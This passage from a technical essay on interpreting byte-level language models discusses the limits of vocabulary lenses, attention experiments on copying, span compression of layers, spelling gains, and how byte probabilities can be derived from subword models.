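Vocabulary readouts lose more than attribution does. A logit lens on a byte model returns a ranked list of bytes. If a middle layer represents a spider, the most useful byte it could return is "s", which fits "silk" and "six" equally well. The J-lens may not help, because it averages effects on present and later outputs. The spider representation might raise the scores of "s", "p", "i", "d", "e" and "r" without showing their order.

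The small byte vocabulary also limits how many dimensions a readout through W_U can show. In a plain byte transformer whose vectors have 1,792 numbers, the width of a model discussed below, W_U has only 256 rows. At least 1,536 dimensions of the residual stream, six sevenths of the total, therefore have no direct effect on any logit except through the normalization scale. Multiplying by a Jacobian first changes which dimensions a lens misses, but not how many. A subword model's W_U has far more rows than dimensions, so a change in any direction can in principle affect its logits. A byte model could represent thousands of concepts in directions that no readout through W_U would show.

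Outside English, the top entry may be only part of a character. UTF-8 uses one byte for each unaccented Latin letter, two for "é" and three for most Chinese characters. Of the 256 possible bytes, only 95 on their own stand for a visible character or a space. Another 64 can only continue a character begun by an earlier byte, and 13 never occur in valid text.

The first byte of a Chinese character does little to identify it, because up to 4,096 characters can share that byte. On Chinese Wikipedia, 64% of the original Qwen3.8's tokens are single characters, so its readouts can show a readable character, while the converted model's readouts can show only one byte, a third of a character. Zhang and colleagues had to add a filter to stop their model from writing byte sequences that don't form characters.

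Methods that don't take their words from the model's token vocabulary should be less affected. A researcher can still collect the passages that activate a sparse autoencoder feature, build a template for a whole word, or match a vector to stored pieces of text. Putting a vector into a new prompt and having the model write out what the vector contains should also work, since a byte model can spell whole words. All of these methods take more computation than a single multiplication by W_U because they require additional runs of the model.

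A possible shortcut for a converted model is to read its vectors with the original model's W_U. Bolmo, which was converted from Olmo 3, looks like a good candidate. Minixhofer and colleagues took the weight changes that instruction training had made to Olmo 3 and added them to Bolmo's global layers. Bolmo's score on following instructions rose from 31.1% to 67.4%, about the same as the instruction-trained Olmo's. The two models' layers therefore seem to use largely compatible coordinates, so Olmo's W_U might still work on Bolmo's vectors.

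No published study seems to have applied a vocabulary lens, a sparse autoencoder or circuit analysis to a byte-level model of text, so most of these points are guesses based on how the methods work rather than on experiments.

### Where a byte model looks when it copies

The closest thing to such a study is an experiment on whether a plain byte transformer forms larger units by itself. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), who are not the group behind the GPT-2 drink study, trained byte and subword models from scratch with 200 million to 3 billion parameters. Both kinds use the Qwen3.5 architecture, in which every fourth layer has full attention and the others use a substitute that needs less computation. At each size, both kinds were trained on roughly the same amount of text.

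The byte models get two kinds of help. For the first 30% of training, each position holds the average of four bytes' vectors, and the model predicts the next four bytes as an unordered group. Each byte's starting vector also includes information about the bytes before it. The model looks up the last five, six, seven and eight bytes in four tables of 32,768 rows each, and averages those rows with the byte's own:

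e = (row for the byte + row for the last 5 + row for the last 6 + row for the last 7 + row for the last 8) / 5

Many different strings share a row in these tables, so the starting vector no longer identifies just one byte. This makes the input harder to interpret than it would be with only 256 possible starting vectors.

Wang and colleagues studied how their 28-layer, billion-parameter model, BYTE-1B, organises text by having it copy ten phrases of six five-letter words, such as "quiet birds cross ocean waves daily", with and without the spaces. For each byte of the copy, they measured the attention to each byte of the original, averaged over the phrases and the attention heads.

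In the middle layers, attention concentrated on a few positions near the ends of words, and several consecutive bytes of the copy attended to the same position. This also happened when the spaces were removed, so the model wasn't just using spaces as markers. The pattern resembles how subword models combine the pieces of a split word at its last piece.

The choice of five-letter words makes this harder to interpret. At the last letter of such a word, the lookup-table row for the last five bytes is a row for exactly that word. The model may attend to that position because it has assembled the word from its letters, or because the table supplied much of the word from the start. Words of three or eleven letters would be a better test, as would a model without the tables. Averaged attention also doesn't show what information the model takes from a position.

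### Seven layers on a shorter sequence

Wang and colleagues then tested whether part of the network could work with larger units alone. They changed no weights, only what a block of layers received:

1. A separate byte model with 200 million parameters reads the prompt. Bytes that it finds hard to predict become the starts of spans, with the threshold set to give about one span for every four bytes.
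2. Just before the chosen block, the vectors in each span are averaged into one.
3. The block processes this shorter sequence.
4. Each byte gets back its original vector plus the change that the block made to the latest completed span.

When the block covered layers 21 to 27, a quarter of the network, results on most tasks stayed close to the unaltered model's. Blocks that started early did much more damage, and results clearly recovered only when the block started at about layer 17 or later. The same treatment badly hurt the subword model almost everywhere.

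The experiment didn't use the positions where the copying test found local representations, although the abstract describes it as restricting layers to those representations. The spans came from another model's uncertainty, and each vector was an average over a span, not the vector at the end of a word. The two sets of boundaries may largely agree, since the end of a word is usually followed by something hard to predict, but someone would have to measure that.

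The comparison with the subword model is also uneven. Four bytes are less than an average English word with its space, whereas four of the subword model's tokens cover about 18 bytes, or several words, and averaging several words together ought to do more harm. The researchers also compressed only the prompt and left newly written text at full resolution, so the late layers may have had little left to do in the prompt. Cutting the prompt into arbitrary groups of four bytes would show whether the boundaries matter.

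The results still suggest a practical way to display a byte model, with one row per span instead of one per letter, using the small model's uncertainty to mark where spans start. They also make it plausible that a vector near the end of a word carries information about the whole word, but they don't show that anyone can decode the word from that vector or that the model's units are words.

In an older study, Choe and colleagues tested whether their byte model captures word meaning. They gave it single words followed by a space and took the vector at the space. If these vectors capture meaning, words that people consider similar should have similar vectors. For the best layer, the correlation between vector similarity and human ratings ranged from 0.31 to 0.46 across seven sets of words. Swivel, a method designed to produce word vectors, did better on all six sets where the researchers could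 compare the two, though only slightly on rare words (0.48 against 0.46). The vector at the space therefore contains some information about a word's meaning, but this way of extracting it is weak.

### Is the extra work useful?

A byte model takes several steps where a subword model takes one. Wang and colleagues' byte models predicted text better than subword models with the same number of parameters, but worse than subword models trained with the same amount of computation. They measured prediction in bits per byte, which Schaeffer and Koyejo showed isn't neutral. Here it favors the subword models, because an untrained byte model scores 8 bits per byte and an untrained model with this subword tokenizer scores about 3.4. The byte models' lead at equal size therefore doesn't come from that bias.

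On question answering, the billion-parameter byte model averaged 54.3% and the subword model 52.8%. When the researchers ran the subword model's layers four times over, it beat the ordinary byte model. Much of the byte model's advantage therefore seems to come from more computation rather than from processing text as letters.

The extra steps vary greatly in difficulty, which helps attribution. BYTE-1B's loss was below 0.1 bits on about 57% of the bytes in the test text, meaning that it gave the right byte a probability above 93%. The bytes with high loss cluster near the boundaries of the local units. An analyst could start with the few bytes where the model's prediction was uncertain and skip most of the spelling.

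### Spelling and other gains

Bytes do give researchers exact access to spelling. Every letter has its own position, so they can patch the "k" in "crookedly" without replacing a whole fragment. The models benefit too. Zhang and colleagues' conversion raised Qwen's score on CUTE, a test of spelling and letter manipulation, from 75.2 to 84.0 when the model had to answer without reasoning first. Its score on swapping characters in Chinese text rose from 13.0 to 50.5.

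But a model can read a character's bytes without knowing much about the character. The converted model got much worse at picking a character that sounds the same as another, with its score falling from 96.5 to 57.5, and it also got worse at counting strokes. A character's three bytes don't indicate its pronunciation, so the model has to relearn such facts for a sequence of bytes that used to be one token.

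A plain byte model also has only one way to encode a given string, so researchers don't need to check how "sampler" was split or add up the probabilities of different splits. But capital letters and translations still spread a concept over several spellings, and patching designs bring back some of the ambiguity because the same word can fall into different patches.

The third gain, avoiding thousands of rare tokens with barely trained rows, also has exceptions. Bolmo adds the row of the longest Olmo token ending at each byte to that byte's vector, which could bring back poorly trained rows. Single bytes can also be rare in training. Wang and colleagues found that H-Net did worst on tabs, line breaks and curly brackets, and they suggest that filtering had removed most of these from its training text. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) argues that byte-level approaches move tokenizer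 design elsewhere more than they remove it, and these cases fit that view.

### Byte probabilities from a subword model

An analyst with questions about letters may not need a byte model, because a subword model already assigns probabilities to strings, as *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) explains. As with "sampler", the probability of a complete text is the sum of the probabilities of all the ways to split it into tokens.

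For the next byte, the analyst needs the probability that the text begins with a given string. This includes tokens that run past the end of the string. Suppose a subword model has these options after "The capital is", again with invented probabilities:

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| " Prague" | 0.45 |
| " Paris" | 0.30 |
| " London" | 0.15 |
| " Pretoria" | 0.05 |
| " P" | 0.05 |

Suppose the token after the short token " P" starts with "r" 60% of the time and with "a" 40% of the time. The continuation begins with " P" with probability 0.45 + 0.30 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.85, and with " Pr" with probability 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.53. The probability of "r" after " P" is therefore 0.53 / 0.85, or about 62%.

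Simply giving the model a prompt that ends in " P" would produce a different answer. The tokenizer would turn the ending into the token " P", and the model would predict "r" with probability 60%, because it has learned what follows that token when the text didn't form one of the longer tokens. In real models this effect can be much larger. Minixhofer and colleagues compare the texts "Hello Wor!" and "Hello World!". A tokenizer would typically make " Wor" a token only in the first, so if a prompt stops after "Hello Wor", the token " Wor" is evidence that "ld" doesn't come next.

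*Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) shows that a subword model has a byte-level counterpart that assigns every text the same probability and requires no retraining. The network still computes with subwords internally, so the logit lens and similar methods can still use its readable vocabulary.

This lets a researcher measure how patching a layer changes the probability of "Prague", however the model splits it, or compare a subword model and a byte model on the same next byte. Direct attribution is harder to carry over, because the probability of " P" is a sum over many tokens and sometimes several steps, and the logarithm of that sum doesn't divide exactly among components. A plain byte transformer gives an exact attribution for "r" against "a", but the researcher usually wants the attribution for " Prague" against " Paris",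 which the subword model gives exactly.
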